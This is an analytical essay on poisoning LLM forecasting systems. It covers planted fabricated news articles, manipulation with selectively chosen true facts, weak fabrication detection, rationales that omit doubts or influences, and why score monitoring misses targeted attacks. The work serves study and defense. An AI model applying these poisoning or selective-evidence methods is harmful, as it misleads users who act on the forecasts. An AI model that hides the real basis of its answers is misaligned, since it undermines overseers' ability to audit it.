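The usual name for these disagreements is *knowledge conflict*, and *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) lists three kinds. A retrieved text can contradict what the model learned in training, two retrieved texts can contradict each other, or the model's memory can be inconsistent, so its answer changes with the wording of the question. Most experiments concern the first kind.

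In early experiments, researchers replaced the correct answer in a passage with another name and found that models often kept their original answer. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that this happened because the edited passages were too clumsy. In one of their examples, ChatGPT kept answering Washington when given a sentence that called London the capital of the USA but still mentioned the Washington Monument.

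Researchers asked eight models questions without any documents, recorded the answers, and had ChatGPT write a fluent new passage supporting a different answer. For example, a passage might name Jeff Dean instead of Demis Hassabis as the chief scientist of Google DeepMind. The models readily accepted the new passage when it was the only evidence, but tended to keep their original answer when a second passage supported it.

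Newer models also defer to a document when it is the only one they are given. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, gave five models 450 factual questions, such as who directed a film, each with one sentence stating a false answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash repeated the false answer 98% to 99% of the time, and at least 97% of the time for the best-known third of the subjects.

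Memory mattered more when the model had already answered the question before it saw the false sentence as a new source. In that test, Claude changed its answer for 95% of the obscure subjects and 72% of the well-known ones. Telling the models to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors had a much larger effect. With that instruction, the three commercial models followed the document only 6% to 12% of the time, and two open models followed it 51% and 71% of the time. These results come from one independent researcher, and the models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly without a document, so they often had no correct answer in memory.

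*Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) avoided that problem by using only questions that all five of its models reliably answered correctly without help. The models still chose the document's false answer most of the time on the researchers' own questions about health, economics and psychology. Across these questions and two older test sets, only about a third of responses mentioned any conflict. Responses that mentioned one were much more likely to keep the correct answer, although Gemini and Qwen sometimes pointed out the conflict and followed the document anyway.

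### What the knowledge cutoff removes

In these experiments, the models were least likely to follow a contradicting passage when they remembered the fact well or when the prompt told them to rely on memory. *Task Matters* (2025) found that models also relied more on memory when the passage was less plausible. None of these conditions protects a forecaster from a planted news article, because the article's author can make it plausible, the model has no memory of the period it describes, and the forecasting task requires the model to use the news.

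When Zhang and Stadie checked the models' memory before their runs on share questions, every model returned "unknown" for about 20 events from 2026. A model whose training data ends before June 2026 has no memory of whether the Federal Trade Commission fined Disney that month. Its general knowledge of how often regulators impose fines, and how large they are, can make a report look unlikely. But unlikely events are in the news every day, so that is rarely enough reason to reject the report.

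A forecaster told to rely on its memory would lose the benefit of retrieval. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) reports results for an 8-billion-parameter model that the company Eternis had trained to forecast. The model answered 86% to 94% of questions correctly when the retrieved news mentioned the correct answer, and 26% to 33% when it did not. Part of that gap may arise because questions are easier when the news already names the answer. Even so, much of the model's skill seems to be picking the right answer out of its sources, and a planted article exploits that skill.

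### Asking models to spot the fabrication

Zhang and Stadie tested whether models can recognize a planted article. They took 195 of the five-passage contexts from their attack, showed a model each passage by itself with the as-of date, and asked whether the passage was fabricated.

| Model | Fabricated passages flagged | Genuine passages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 92% | 20% |
| GPT-5.6 | 100% | 42% |
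| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100% | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 68% |
| All four | 98% | 46% |

A flag from these models is weak evidence that a passage is fabricated. If one passage in five were planted, only about 35% of flagged passages would be fabricated. That share would fall to about 2% if one passage in 100 were planted. A forecaster that dropped every flagged passage would also lose nearly half its genuine news.

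The models did much better when the researchers told them that exactly one of the five passages was fabricated. They identified the fabricated passage in 94% of contexts, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. The planted passage came first in the original contexts, and Zhang and Stadie do not report shuffling the passages for this test, so a tendency to choose the first passage could have raised the figure.

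Given the 94% result, Zhang and Stadie's conclusion that a model can't tell a planted article from genuine news seems too strong. The models seem to be good at picking the most suspicious of several passages but bad at deciding how suspicious a passage must be before they call it fabricated. They have to make that second decision when they judge one passage alone, and much genuine news about events after the cutoff also looks suspicious because the model can't confirm it. In practice, the number of fabricated passages isn't known in advance, and on most days it is probably zero.

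The signal also seems to come from how an invented story reads, since the models cannot determine that it is false. Used as a passage filter, the same question removed genuine articles with one altered fact about as often as unaltered ones.

### What the forecasters write about the article

The models' suspicions about invented events rarely appear in the rationales for their forecasts. Zhang and Stadie used Gemini 3.7 Flash to label the written rationale for each attacked forecast on share questions, and checked a sample of the labels by hand. The invented event was a stated reason for 95% of the single-retrieval forecasts, and only 6% of the rationales included any doubt that it had happened. For individual agents in the AIA Forecaster, the figures were 77% and 4%.

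The forecasting prompt asked for a rationale of only two or three sentences, so some models may have had doubts and left them out. Similarly, in Luo and colleagues' multiple-choice tests, Gemini and two open models mentioned a conflict more often in their reasoning, which chat services often hide, than in the justification for the user. But a doubt helps the user only if it appears in the rationale or changes the forecast.

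The AIA Forecaster's supervisor expressed doubt more often. In 29% of attacked runs, its rationale included the caveat that the event came from a single wire report or was missing from other coverage. But the supervisor needs high confidence to override the agents' average, and thin sourcing tends to lower confidence. It overrode the average in only 10 of the 300 runs with the article forced into the context. In the own-retrieval runs, every override that favored the article came after the supervisor's own searches had returned the article. Zhang and Stadie suggest a rule that discounts single-source events but haven't tested one.

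### Whether the written reasons are the real ones

Auditing rationales is useful only if they reflect what influenced the forecast. Sarfati and colleagues tested this with the Eternis model by changing its sources and checking whether its reasoning changed too.

They first removed genuine articles one at a time, 1,303 in all. In 460 cases, the model's stated probability moved by more than 0.05. In 107 of those (23%), the reasoning changed no more than it would between two runs with identical sources. An article can therefore affect a forecast without visibly changing the explanation. The 23% may be too high because each probability was an average of only three answers, so some of the shifts were probably chance.

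Planted articles were much easier to trace. The researchers added one misleading article to each of 489 questions. The model adopted the false evidence and cited it on 81% of the questions, mentioned the article without adopting its evidence on 15%, and adopted the evidence without mentioning the article on 2.5%. Anyone investigating a suspicious forecast should therefore start with the articles its rationale cites. A citation doesn't prove that an article caused the shift, so the investigator should also rerun the forecast without each cited article in turn.

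Asking a model to reason more may not protect it much against planted articles. The researchers made a larger, 32-billion-parameter version of the model answer immediately, without reasoning. On 67% of questions, this answer matched the one it usually gave after reasoning. Its confidence was nearly the same either way, and reasoning improved accuracy by 1.9 percentage points. If a planted article shapes the answer before the reasoning starts, the reasoning may mostly justify that answer. However, the researchers didn't run this test with planted articles, and larger commercial models may benefit more from reasoning.

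Sarfati and colleagues also trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to estimate whether an answer was correct. When they added or removed an article, the probe's estimate moved in the same direction as the forecast 84% of the time, and 79% of the time in the 107 cases where the reasoning hadn't changed. A company that runs an open model could use such a probe to find forecasts whose explanations leave something out. Customers of a commercial service usually can't, because they have no access to the model's internals.

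### Publisher labels and the number of articles

The publisher's name made almost no difference to Lu and Zhang's basic Qwen forecaster, whereas a human analyst would usually trust a Reuters report more than the same text on an unknown blog. When Lu and Zhang gave identical planted articles different publishers, forecasts moved towards YES by 0.215 with the names of major wire services, 0.212 with obscure sites and 0.214 with the outlets that appeared most often in the archive.

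Lu and Zhang conclude that the forecaster ignores where an article comes from, but the forecasting step may never have received the source label. It reads bullet-point summaries, and the instructions for writing them ask for details that help with the forecast and don't mention the publisher. The result shows that this system gives no protection based on source, but it doesn't show that a 7-billion-parameter model would treat Reuters and a blog alike if it saw both names. Zhang and Stadie's prompt does show a source beside each passage, but they didn't test different labels on the same article. An auditor can easily run that test, and should check that the label is kept through every step before the forecast.

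The same small models also treated more coverage as evidence that an event would happen. The average forecast in Lu and Zhang's clean runs rose from 0.20 with no retrieved articles to 0.46 with three to five. Those averages may cover different questions, and events that attract more coverage may also be likelier. But on the same 500 questions, turning retrieval on still raised the basic Qwen forecaster's average from 0.33 to 0.49 and Hermes's from 0.42 to 0.48, although only 15% of the questions resolved YES.

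One likely reason is that journalists write about things that might happen and seldom report that nothing will happen. A model that counts every report of a possible bankruptcy as evidence will therefore drift towards YES, even if all the reports are true. Lu and Zhang's calibrated forecaster had an explicit warning that coverage of a possibility is not evidence for it, but five placebo articles still raised its forecasts by 0.070, about twice as much as they raised the basic version's. Some placebos may have leaned towards YES, however. Neither study reports whether frontier models have this bias.

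### Two planted articles that disagree

When Zhang and Stadie planted two opposing articles, the models forecast share price moves as large as when they planted only one. The models mentioned the disagreement in 83% of the 614 rationales the researchers audited, but never hedged about which way the share would move.

Adding a genuine article beside the planted one didn't help either, and forecasts still followed the attacker 87% of the time. The researchers also gave three planted articles to models that had a confident opposing view. The share of forecasts too small to act on rose by three percentage points, less than the 15-point rise the researchers had decided in advance to count as hedging.

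The AIA Forecaster did somewhat better because its agents took different sides and their forecasts partly cancelled out. A second, opposing article cut the share of its forecasts that followed the attacker from 79% to 53%. But the disagreement did not make the system more cautious. With both articles, 61% of its forecasts were too small to act on, compared with 76% on clean news.

These results are weaker evidence of overconfidence than they seem. The articles had opposite implications, but both could be true. Texas Instruments could sign a large supply deal and face an antitrust suit in the same week, and the best forecast would then combine the two effects. The researchers ran the experiment only on share questions, and their prompt asked for a single percentage return, which can't show how uncertain the model is. A better test would use articles that can't both be true, such as one reporting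 that a merger has closed and another that it has collapsed, and ask for a probability or a range.

### Separating the explanations

Zhang and Stadie argue that models defer to retrieved text mainly because they have no way to check a new event. This can't be the whole explanation, because the models in Jeripity Venkata's study followed a single false sentence even about well-known facts. To measure how much it matters that a model has no memory of an event, a researcher could write matched false articles about events just before and just after the model's training cutoff and use the same forecasting prompt for both. If models rejected many more of the articles about events before the cutoff, the lack of memory would be an important part of the explanation.

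A forecaster with a search tool can also check a story by looking for other reports of it. Many outlets would report a real $2.5 billion fine against Disney within hours. In an archive of a few thousand passages, the absence of other reports is much weaker evidence that a story is false, so the frozen archive may have weakened the best check available. Repeating the test with a much larger archive would show whether forecasters discount a major event that only one outlet reports.

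The task instructions probably matter too, since changing them had a large effect in the factual tests. But a mild warning evidently isn't enough. Zhang and Stadie's prompt warned that the evidence might be unreliable and told the model to "weigh it critically", yet most forecasts still followed the article. Lu and Zhang's calibrated forecaster had a stronger warning but also a stricter relevance filter, so we can't isolate the warning's effect. An experiment could do so by keeping the passages fixed and changing only the warning, from none at all to a statement that exactly one passage is fabricated. It should also include genuine articles, because otherwise a warning that makes the model ignore all news would look like a successful defense.

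Training could also explain the deference, since developers want models to answer from the documents a user supplies. In Luo and colleagues' multiple-choice tests, GPT and Claude kept their own answers more often than Gemini did. That suggests developers' choices matter, but these models differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of training. A more informative test would compare versions of one open model before and after each stage of training, using the same planted articles.

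Some deference is also correct if nearly all retrieved news is genuine. A researcher could test whether this explains a model's deference by telling it what share of retrieved articles is fabricated. Suppose a forecaster would answer 0.15 without an article and 0.95 with one known to be genuine. If one in five articles is fabricated, and a fabricated one carries no information, it should answer 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.79. If half are fabricated, it should answer 0.55. A forecaster that still answered 0.95 would be ignoring the fabrication rate it was given, and better instructions or training might correct that without a new way to check the news.

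## Misleading a forecaster with true statements only

Even if a forecaster could recognize every fabricated article, its forecasts would still depend on which genuine articles it saw. An attacker can exploit this by publishing only accurate statements that lead the forecaster to the wrong conclusion.

Suppose the question is whether a bank will fail this year. An article may correctly report that three banks with the same credit rating failed last year but leave out the 397 that survived, so a base rate below 1% looks like a trend. Three outlets may also report the same warning letter from a regulator. If the letter doubles the odds, a forecast of 0.15 should rise to 0.26, but a model that counts the three reports as separate warnings multiplies the odds by eight and forecasts 0.585. Emphasis and order can also mislead. An article that mentions a director's resignation straight after a fall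 in deposits can lead the reader to connect the two without claiming a connection.

### Three facts out of twelve

Selecting which facts a forecaster sees can do as much damage as repeating one fact. Suppose twelve independent facts bear on the question, and the forecast again starts at 0.15. Six of the facts double the odds and six halve them, so a reader who knows all twelve stays at 0.15. A reader who sees only three of the facts that double the odds multiplies the starting odds of 0.176 by eight and reaches a forecast of 0.585. Seeing only the six that double the odds would bring the forecast to 0.92. In both cases the reader weighs each fact correctly, and the only mistake is treating the facts as a fair sample.

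How much to discount the facts depends on how they were selected. Suppose each fact has a 2/3 chance of being favorable if the answer is yes and a 1/3 chance if it is no. A favorable fact then doubles the odds of yes, and an unfavorable one halves them. Three facts drawn at random would all be favorable 30% of the time if the answer is yes and 4% of the time if it is no, so seeing three favorable facts should multiply the odds by eight. But someone who can search all twelve facts will find at least three favorable ones 99.9% of the time if the answer is yes and 82% of the time if it is no. Seeing three favorable facts chosen this way should therefore multiply the odds by only 1.22.

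| What the forecaster believes about the three facts | Odds multiplied by | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| They are a random sample | 8 | 0.585 |
| There is a 10% chance that someone chose them for being favorable | 3.2 | 0.36 |
| Someone chose them and had room for only three | 1.22 | 0.18 |
| Someone chose them and would have shown every favorable fact | 1/64 | 0.003 |

If the forecaster assigns even a 10% chance that someone selected the facts, its forecast rises only about half as much, because three favorable facts out of three are much more likely under selection than by chance.

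### What a suspicious audience would infer

The last row of the table follows the reasoning of the economist Paul Milgrom, who in 1981 analyzed a seller who can withhold facts about a product but cannot lie about it. A buyer who knows that the seller would show any good news infers that whatever the seller withholds is bad. In the example, a reader who sees three favorable facts infers that the other nine are unfavorable. Someone who has six favorable facts therefore does better to show all six. The reader then infers that the remaining six are unfavorable and returns to 0.15, so withholding them has no effect.

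Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow showed in 2011 that a persuader can change even a rational audience's decisions by choosing what to investigate and committing to report the result. Suppose a client will buy a contract on an event only if they think its probability is at least 0.5, and they initially estimate it at 0.15. The persuader designs a test that always comes out favorable if the event will happen, and does so 17.6% of the time if it won't. The test comes out favorable 30% of the time, and each favorable result raises the client's estimate to 0.5. The client therefore buys twice as often as the event happens, without having made a mistake. Averaged over all results, the client's estimate is still 0.15, so an auditor who measured only the average shift would find none.

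Both theories assume the audience has information that a model cannot get from search results. Milgrom's buyer knows who is choosing the facts and what else that person could have shown. A forecaster retrieves results from many outlets, and a fact may be missing because no one reported it, because it ranked just below the cut-off or because the relevance filter removed it. Kamenica and Gentzkow's client also knows how the test works, whereas an attacker doesn't announce a rule for choosing articles. Without this information, a model has little basis for discounting the articles it finds and may well treat them as a fair sample.

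An attacker who can only publish is also at a disadvantage, because they can't delete the six unfavorable facts. They have to crowd them out by putting the favorable ones into enough articles to fill the top results. This should be easiest on obscure questions.

### Propaganda with real results

*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) models an audience that updates rationally on each result but doesn't account for how the results were selected. The model is based on the tobacco industry, which in 1954 sent a pamphlet emphasizing favorable research to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers. In the simulations, scientists test a new treatment that works slightly more often than the established one, which succeeds half the time. Policy makers start out doubtful and update by Bayes' rule on results from some of the scientists. They also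 hear from a propagandist, who passes on real results, but only those in which the new treatment did badly.

In many of the simulations, the scientists agreed that the new treatment was better while the policy makers became nearly certain that it was worse. Some of this happened because policy makers could count the same result twice, once from a scientist and once from the propagandist. When the researchers removed the double counting, the propagandist had less influence but the pattern remained.

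The propagandist needs noisy evidence. If the new treatment works 55% of the time, a trial with ten patients has a 26% chance of a success rate below half. With 1,000 patients, that chance is under 0.1%, so the propagandist would have almost no misleading results to share. Much of the news about an open forecasting question resembles the small trials, because a single poll or one quarter's sales figures can easily point the wrong way.

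Policy makers who listened to more scientists were harder to mislead. But adding scientists without increasing the number each policy maker listened to often made beliefs worse, because the propagandist had more misleading results to choose from. By analogy, a forecaster that keeps five passages may gain no protection from searching a larger archive.

### Experiments with language models

In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether selected facts could make models accept rumors. They used 1,090 false or unverified Twitter rumors about six news events, including the Charlie Hebdo attack and the Germanwings crash. GPT-4.1-mini selected material from discussions that the dataset labeled as true or as not rumors, arranged it into a series of posts that suggested the rumor without presenting it as established,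 and checked each post against the source material. Fourteen models summarized the posts without being shown the rumor, then judged whether the posts supported it.

Twelve of the 14 models accepted more than 65% of the rumors. Commercial models accepted 74.4% on average, and open ones 70.3%. In one case, the posts mentioned a police officer early in their account of the Charlie Hebdo attack and later reported his death. A model concluded, with a stated confidence of 0.92, that he was the first victim, although the posts did not establish the order of the deaths.

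An earlier version of the study, *Lying with Truths* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), gives results for each model, ranging from 42.4% for Claude 4.5 Haiku to 91.5% for the much older Claude 3 Haiku. None of the 14 models is a current frontier model, so the rates may not carry over to the best forecasters.

Results from the earlier version also suggest that selecting and revising the material matters more than ordering it. On the Charlie Hebdo rumors, the full method succeeded 77.0% of the time, compared with 69.7% without the step that split the draft into posts and optimized their order. A single prompt that did everything at once succeeded 26.8% of the time. However, the three methods also differed in their prompts and in how many times they called the model.

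Combining several models' judgments helped little. Majority votes among five runs accepted 59.6% to 75.0% of the rumors, depending on the group of models. A judge that read the posts and all five reports accepted 57.7% to 69.5%. All five runs had read the same selection of posts, so their agreement added no evidence.

These rates probably overstate what true statements alone can do. Some of the unverified rumors may be true, and the posts' accuracy depends on GPT-4.1-mini's own check. Some drafts also come close to stating the rumor. For example, for the rumor that the Ottawa shooting suspect had converted to Islam, the draft said that reports had mentioned a conversion.

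The study's questions were also about past events, and it recorded acceptance rather than a probability. A literature search found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that measured how true but selected evidence changes a forecast. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) comes closer in one respect, because it measured confidence. Accurate but incomplete evidence slightly raised models' confidence, which was reasonable because the missing evidence supported the same answer.

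An auditor could fill this gap with a frozen archive. For each question, the auditor would collect about a dozen genuine passages and run the forecaster on each one alone to see which way it moves the forecast. The auditor would then compare forecasts made from all the passages, from three chosen at random, and from the three that move the forecast most in one direction. The difference between the last two forecasts would measure the effect of selection. In another run, the auditor could tell the forecaster that an interested party had chosen the passages, to test whether it discounts them.

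### Why checking each passage misses the problem

Two similar cases need different remedies. In one, an attacker changes a single fact in an article, as Zhang and Stadie did in one of their tests. The altered article is false, and comparing it with the original would expose the change. In the other, genuine coverage suggests the wrong forecast although nobody has chosen it to mislead. Lu and Zhang found this in their clean runs, where their forecaster was badly wrong on questions involving a reported apology letter from Zelensky to Trump and a media deal between ESPN and the NFL. They suggest that the model treats any relevant report as strong evidence. Weighing each report better would help with that error, but a biased selection can still mislead a forecaster that weighs every report correctly.

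A fact-checker that examines passages one at a time would approve all three favorable facts in the twelve-fact example because each is true, and would miss the error, which lies in the facts left out. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, acknowledges this limit, noting that a claim can be logically sound and still mislead because readers infer more than it states. Formal methods do much better against plain errors. VeriFin, a system the survey describes, checks financial claims against companies' filings and accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, but such a check gives no grounds for rejecting three correct figures picked from twelve.

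Human fact-checkers consider omissions. According to *Recon, Answer, Verify* (2025), PolitiFact's "Half True" rating covers statements that are partly accurate but leave out important details or take things out of context. Automating that judgment is harder. *RCMN* (2026) found that models could often use a claim and its immediate context to predict how readers would interpret the message, but were much less reliable at identifying how it misled, especially when that depended on omitted information. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) lists eight kinds of omission in news, including missing background and missing comparisons. A checker needs information from outside the passage to notice either of these.

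Removing the most influential passage isn't a reliable remedy either. Hu and colleagues measured how far each post, shown alone, moved the beliefs of six open models, then deleted the most influential post from sets that had already misled another model. This changed the verdict from true to false in only 15.5% of cases, compared with 4.8% when they deleted a random post. Adding the same influential posts to ordinary reporting about the event barely changed average belief in the rumor, so the posts misled the models mainly in combination with the others.

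Hu and colleagues also built a monitor that examines the whole set of posts and raises an alarm if they strongly promote a claim that no single post would establish. It caught 91.1% of the misleading sets and wrongly flagged 4.4% of sets of ordinary posts in date order. It would raise false alarms more often on true claims promoted in the same way, because it found direct support in only 38.8% of those sets.

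Warning the models about these alarms, and letting them answer "uncertain", improved their decisions by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points. But the test had 158 rumors and 80 true claims, and "uncertain" counted as correct for a rumor. A model that accepted no claims would have scored 66%, while the models with the monitor reached at most 76.8%. Much of the gain may therefore come from accepting fewer claims, true or false. The rule would also fail for forecasts. Genuine articles can rarely establish an outcome before it happens, so the alarm would sound on almost every question with strong evidence on one side.

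### Searching for contrary evidence

A forecaster can try to recover the missing facts by searching for reasons its answer might be wrong. In the twelve-fact example, finding three unfavorable facts to offset the attacker's three brings the forecast back from 0.585 to 0.15. Finding two lowers it to 0.26, and finding one lowers it to 0.41. Even partial success helps, if the contrary facts are in the archive and the search can find them. They may be hard to find when the contrary evidence is that nothing happened, because journalists seldom report that.

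None of these studies tested such a search against selected true evidence. The closest is Zhang and Stadie's test with two opposing invented articles. Among share forecasts that had originally opposed the attacker, adding the second article cut the reversal rate from 80% to 41%. If the two articles had cancelled out, the rate should have been near 17%, as in clean re-runs. Contrary evidence may therefore undo much of an attack without restoring the original forecast, but a model may respond differently to genuine contrary facts than to an invented article.

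Searching for contrary evidence can also create an error. Suppose nine of the twelve facts are favorable and three are unfavorable. The full set justifies a forecast of 0.92, but a forecaster that uses only three from each side stays at 0.15. Weatherall and colleagues simulated this kind of balance with a journalist who reported one result for each side in every round. Policy makers' beliefs were never more accurate than when the journalist reported two random results or all of them, and were often much less accurate. Their beliefs still moved towards the truth, but more slowly.

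A better search would try to find all the relevant facts instead of an equal number from each side. For an election, the forecaster would look for every recent poll, and for a bank, how many similar banks failed and how many survived. It should also trace reports to their original source, so that eight articles about one regulator's letter count once. These searches suit questions whose relevant facts can be listed in full. No such list exists for a question about a minister's intentions, so there is no way to tell how many relevant facts the search missed.

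## Why average accuracy does not reveal the manipulation

Poisoning may not show up in a forecaster's track record, even though misleading sources might be expected to make forecasts worse. When Zhang and Stadie scored their share forecasts against actual prices, the overall record barely changed. The harm appeared only when they split the questions by whether the share later moved in the direction the planted article suggested, which could happen even though the article's event was invented.

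| Questions | Right direction on clean news | Right direction with the planted article |
|---|---|---|
| All 183 | 48% | 52% |
| Article's direction proved wrong (87) | 50% | 15% |
| Article's direction proved right (96) | 46% | 86% |

### Why the two halves cancel

If the article points the right way, a forecast is correct when it follows the article. If the article points the wrong way, a forecast is correct when it doesn't. The 86% and the 15% therefore describe the same behaviour, because forecasts followed the article about 86% of the time in one group and 85% in the other. Call the share of forecasts that follow the article f, and the share of articles whose direction proves right h. Then

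accuracy = h × f + (1 − h) × (1 − f)

Here h is 96/183, or 52%, and the formula also gives an accuracy of 52%. An attacker who can't predict the market will have an h of about one half. When h is exactly one half, the formula gives an accuracy of 50%, no matter how closely the forecaster follows the article.

Average accuracy stayed level only because the forecaster did no better than a coin toss on clean news. A forecaster that was right 60% of the time on clean news would have dropped to about 52% in the same test. Zhang and Stadie conclude that accuracy can't reveal this attack, but they have shown this only for short-term share returns, whose direction is very hard to predict.

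Average accuracy probably would reveal the attack on Zhang and Stadie's prediction-market questions, because the attacker argued against the market's favourite on most of them, and favourites usually win. The reversal rates in the forced-context test imply that about 81% of attacked forecasts ended up on the attacker's side. If 70% of favourites win, the formula gives an accuracy of 0.3 × 0.81 + 0.7 × 0.19, or 38%, whereas backing every favourite would score 70%. Zhang and Stadie don't report accuracy on these questions, but a drop close to that size would be easy to notice.

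Even for shares, "unchanged" is imprecise. The 95% interval for the change in accuracy runs from a fall of 3 points to a rise of 12, and the average error in the forecast return grew by 0.27 percentage points.

The same split appeared on ForecastBench's share questions. Overall accuracy was 55% on clean news and 56% under attack. Accuracy fell from 51% to 27% on questions where the planted article pointed in the wrong direction, and rose from 58% to 88% where it pointed in the right one. These changes are smaller than in the main test, which fits the weaker effect of planted articles on 30-day forecasts.

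### What the user loses

A user who trades on the attacked forecasts is mostly making bets the attacker chose. If the attacker is guessing, the user wins about half of those bets before fees, and has paid for forecasts that contain little more than the attacker's guesses.

But the attacker may know the outcome in advance. Someone who knows a company is about to report poor results could publish a false story with good news and sell shares to the forecaster's users. The article would then point in the wrong direction almost every time, so the 15% figure would apply. A few such cases would barely change the average accuracy over several hundred questions.

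Trading profits don't reliably reveal manipulation either. *TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) replayed one October of American share prices to agents that could trade about 100 stocks. An agent that chose its own tools earned 7.8% without news and 11.6% with genuine news. With fabricated stories in its feed, it still earned 5.3%. A second agent, which followed a fixed sequence of steps, earned 5.8% with the fabricated stories. Yan and colleagues argue that its steady returns hide how the stories drove its decisions. But they give no result for that agent without the fabricated stories, so the effect on its returns is unknown, and a single month is very little data.

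### Why Lu and Zhang's scores changed so much

Lu and Zhang found large changes in the Brier score, which seems to contradict the flat average on shares. Their results depend on how the attacker's direction was chosen:

| Planted articles | Calibrated Qwen forecaster | Basic Qwen forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.184 | 0.250 |
| Five balanced placebos | 0.227 | 0.272 |
| Five arguing against the clean forecast | 0.372 | 0.346 |
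| Five arguing for YES | 0.432 | 0.451 |
| Five arguing for NO | 0.177 | 0.217 |

Only 15% of the questions resolved YES, so an attacker was wrong 85% of the time when always arguing for YES and right 85% of the time when always arguing for NO. An attacker who argued against each clean forecast was wrong whenever that forecast was on the right side.

The forecasters' existing bias matters too. If an attack moves every forecast by d, the average Brier score changes by

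2d × (average clean forecast − share of questions resolving YES) + d²

Before the YES articles, the calibrated forecaster's average forecast was 0.39, which was already 0.24 too high. The articles raised its forecasts by 0.29 on average, so the formula predicts that its score would worsen by 0.139 + 0.084 = 0.223. It actually worsened by 0.248. The 0.139, more than half of the predicted damage, comes from adding to the existing bias.

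The NO articles lowered forecasts by an average of 0.077. If every forecast had moved by that amount, the score would have improved by 0.031. It improved by only 0.007 because the attack moved some forecasts much further than others, which adds error.

An improved average can also hide serious damage to individual forecasts. On the *Dune* question, which resolved YES, the NO attack worsened the basic forecaster's score from 0.0025 to 0.7225, while the forecaster's average over all 500 questions improved from 0.250 to 0.217.

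### The cost of a small shift

For a forecaster without such a bias, small shifts cost surprisingly little. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, gives the short derivation. If an event has probability p and the forecaster answers q, the expected Brier score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term on the right is the uncertainty that even a perfect forecaster can't remove. The second is the penalty for being wrong about the probability. If the forecaster is calibrated, we can use its clean forecast as p. An attack that moves the forecast by d then adds d² to the expected score. With p = 0.3, a shift of 0.10 raises the expected score from 0.21 to 0.22, and a shift of 0.05 adds only 0.0025.

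The cost to a particular user can be much larger. Suppose a contract that pays $1 costs 38 cents, and an attack has raised the forecast from 0.30 to 0.40. A user who would not have bought the contract now does, and loses 8 cents per contract on average. At a price of 25 or 45 cents, the user would have made the same choice without the attack, and so loses nothing from the shift.

The Brier score reacts so weakly because it averages over many decisions that the manipulation doesn't affect. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* that the score is proportional to the average loss from a user's decisions over every possible threshold from 0 to 1. In the example, the shift causes losses only at thresholds between 0.30 and 0.40, a tenth of that range. Flores and colleagues propose a version that averages only over the thresholds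 users face. For someone who trades contracts priced between 30 and 40 cents, the average loss from the same shift would be ten times as large.

### How many questions it takes to notice

An expected difference of 0.01 is also hard to tell from luck. Suppose the owner has both the clean and the attacked forecast for every question and compares their scores once the questions resolve. With p = 0.3 and d = 0.10, the attacked forecast scores 0.07 worse if the event doesn't happen, which has a 70% chance, and 0.13 better if it does. These differences average out to the expected 0.01, but the result on any one question is almost no evidence that the attack made the forecasts worse.

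The standard error measures how far the average difference typically strays from its expected value by chance. For N independent questions it is 2d√(p(1 − p)/N), which follows from a variance formula in MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?* The expected difference d² equals two standard errors when

N = 16p(1 − p)/d²

A shift of d = 0.10 takes 336 resolved questions at p = 0.3 and 400 at p = 0.5. MacKay also reaches 400. At p = 0.3, a shift of 0.20 would take 84 questions and a shift of 0.05 would take 1,344.

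Even with 336 questions, the owner has only a 50% chance of seeing a difference of at least two standard errors, because the observed difference will fall below its expected value half the time. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 680 questions.

Simulations also show how much luck affects forecasting contests. In Aldous's simulated 100-question contests, a forecaster whose probabilities were typically off by 0.10 still beat a perfect one 13% of the time. According to *Wisdom of the crowds forecasting the 2018 FIFA Men's World Cup* (2020), even if the winner of a real contest with 57 entrants had given exactly the right probabilities, they would have needed about 576 matches to have a 95% chance of winning.

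The owner of a deployed forecaster is usually in a worse position because they have no clean forecasts for comparison. They can only compare this period's score with one from an earlier period, which contains different questions. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0.05 and 0.95, as in Aldous's simulations, detecting a shift of 0.10 this way would take more than 3,000 questions in each period. An owner who had clean forecasts could compare the two sets directly, without waiting for outcomes, and would detect a steady shift of 0.10 within a handful of questions.

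These calculations also assume that the attack affects every question, but a real attacker may care about only one. If the attack shifts one forecast in 100 by 0.10, the number of questions needed rises from 336 to about 34,000. Even the Tether attack, which raised the score on one question by 0.88, would add less than 0.002 to the average score over 500 questions.

### What to monitor and what to ask for

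Score monitoring can catch a large attack that affects many questions and usually pushes forecasts the wrong way. A rise from 0.184 to 0.372 over 500 questions would be obvious, although the owner would still have to rule out harder questions or a change of model. Monitoring may miss small or targeted attacks, and it works only after questions resolve, when users may already have traded. A stable or improving score is no evidence that the sources are clean, as the NO attack shows.

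Zhang and Stadie go further and say that monitoring a forecaster's output doesn't help, so detection has to happen on the retrieved passages. A test of average accuracy doesn't support so broad a conclusion. Lu and Zhang suggest checking calibration against market prices or crowd forecasts, which at least gives the owner a benchmark for the same questions. The owner can also compare a forecast with the market price before the question resolves, as the untested safeguard in Cassi's forecaster does.

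An auditor who commissions a poisoning test should ask for accuracy split by whether the planted article pointed to the correct answer, and for the clean accuracy on the same questions. For yes/no questions, the auditor should also ask for Brier scores split by the attacker's direction and by the outcome. Lu and Zhang don't report that split, so readers can't tell how much the NO attack damaged forecasts on the roughly 75 questions that resolved YES.

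The split shows how much an article controlled the forecasts, but not whether its influence was harmful. A genuine article also makes forecasts worse when it points the wrong way. But informative news points the right way more often than not, so a good forecaster that follows it becomes more accurate overall. An auditor needs the overall average as well as the split, and should run the same test with genuine articles for comparison.

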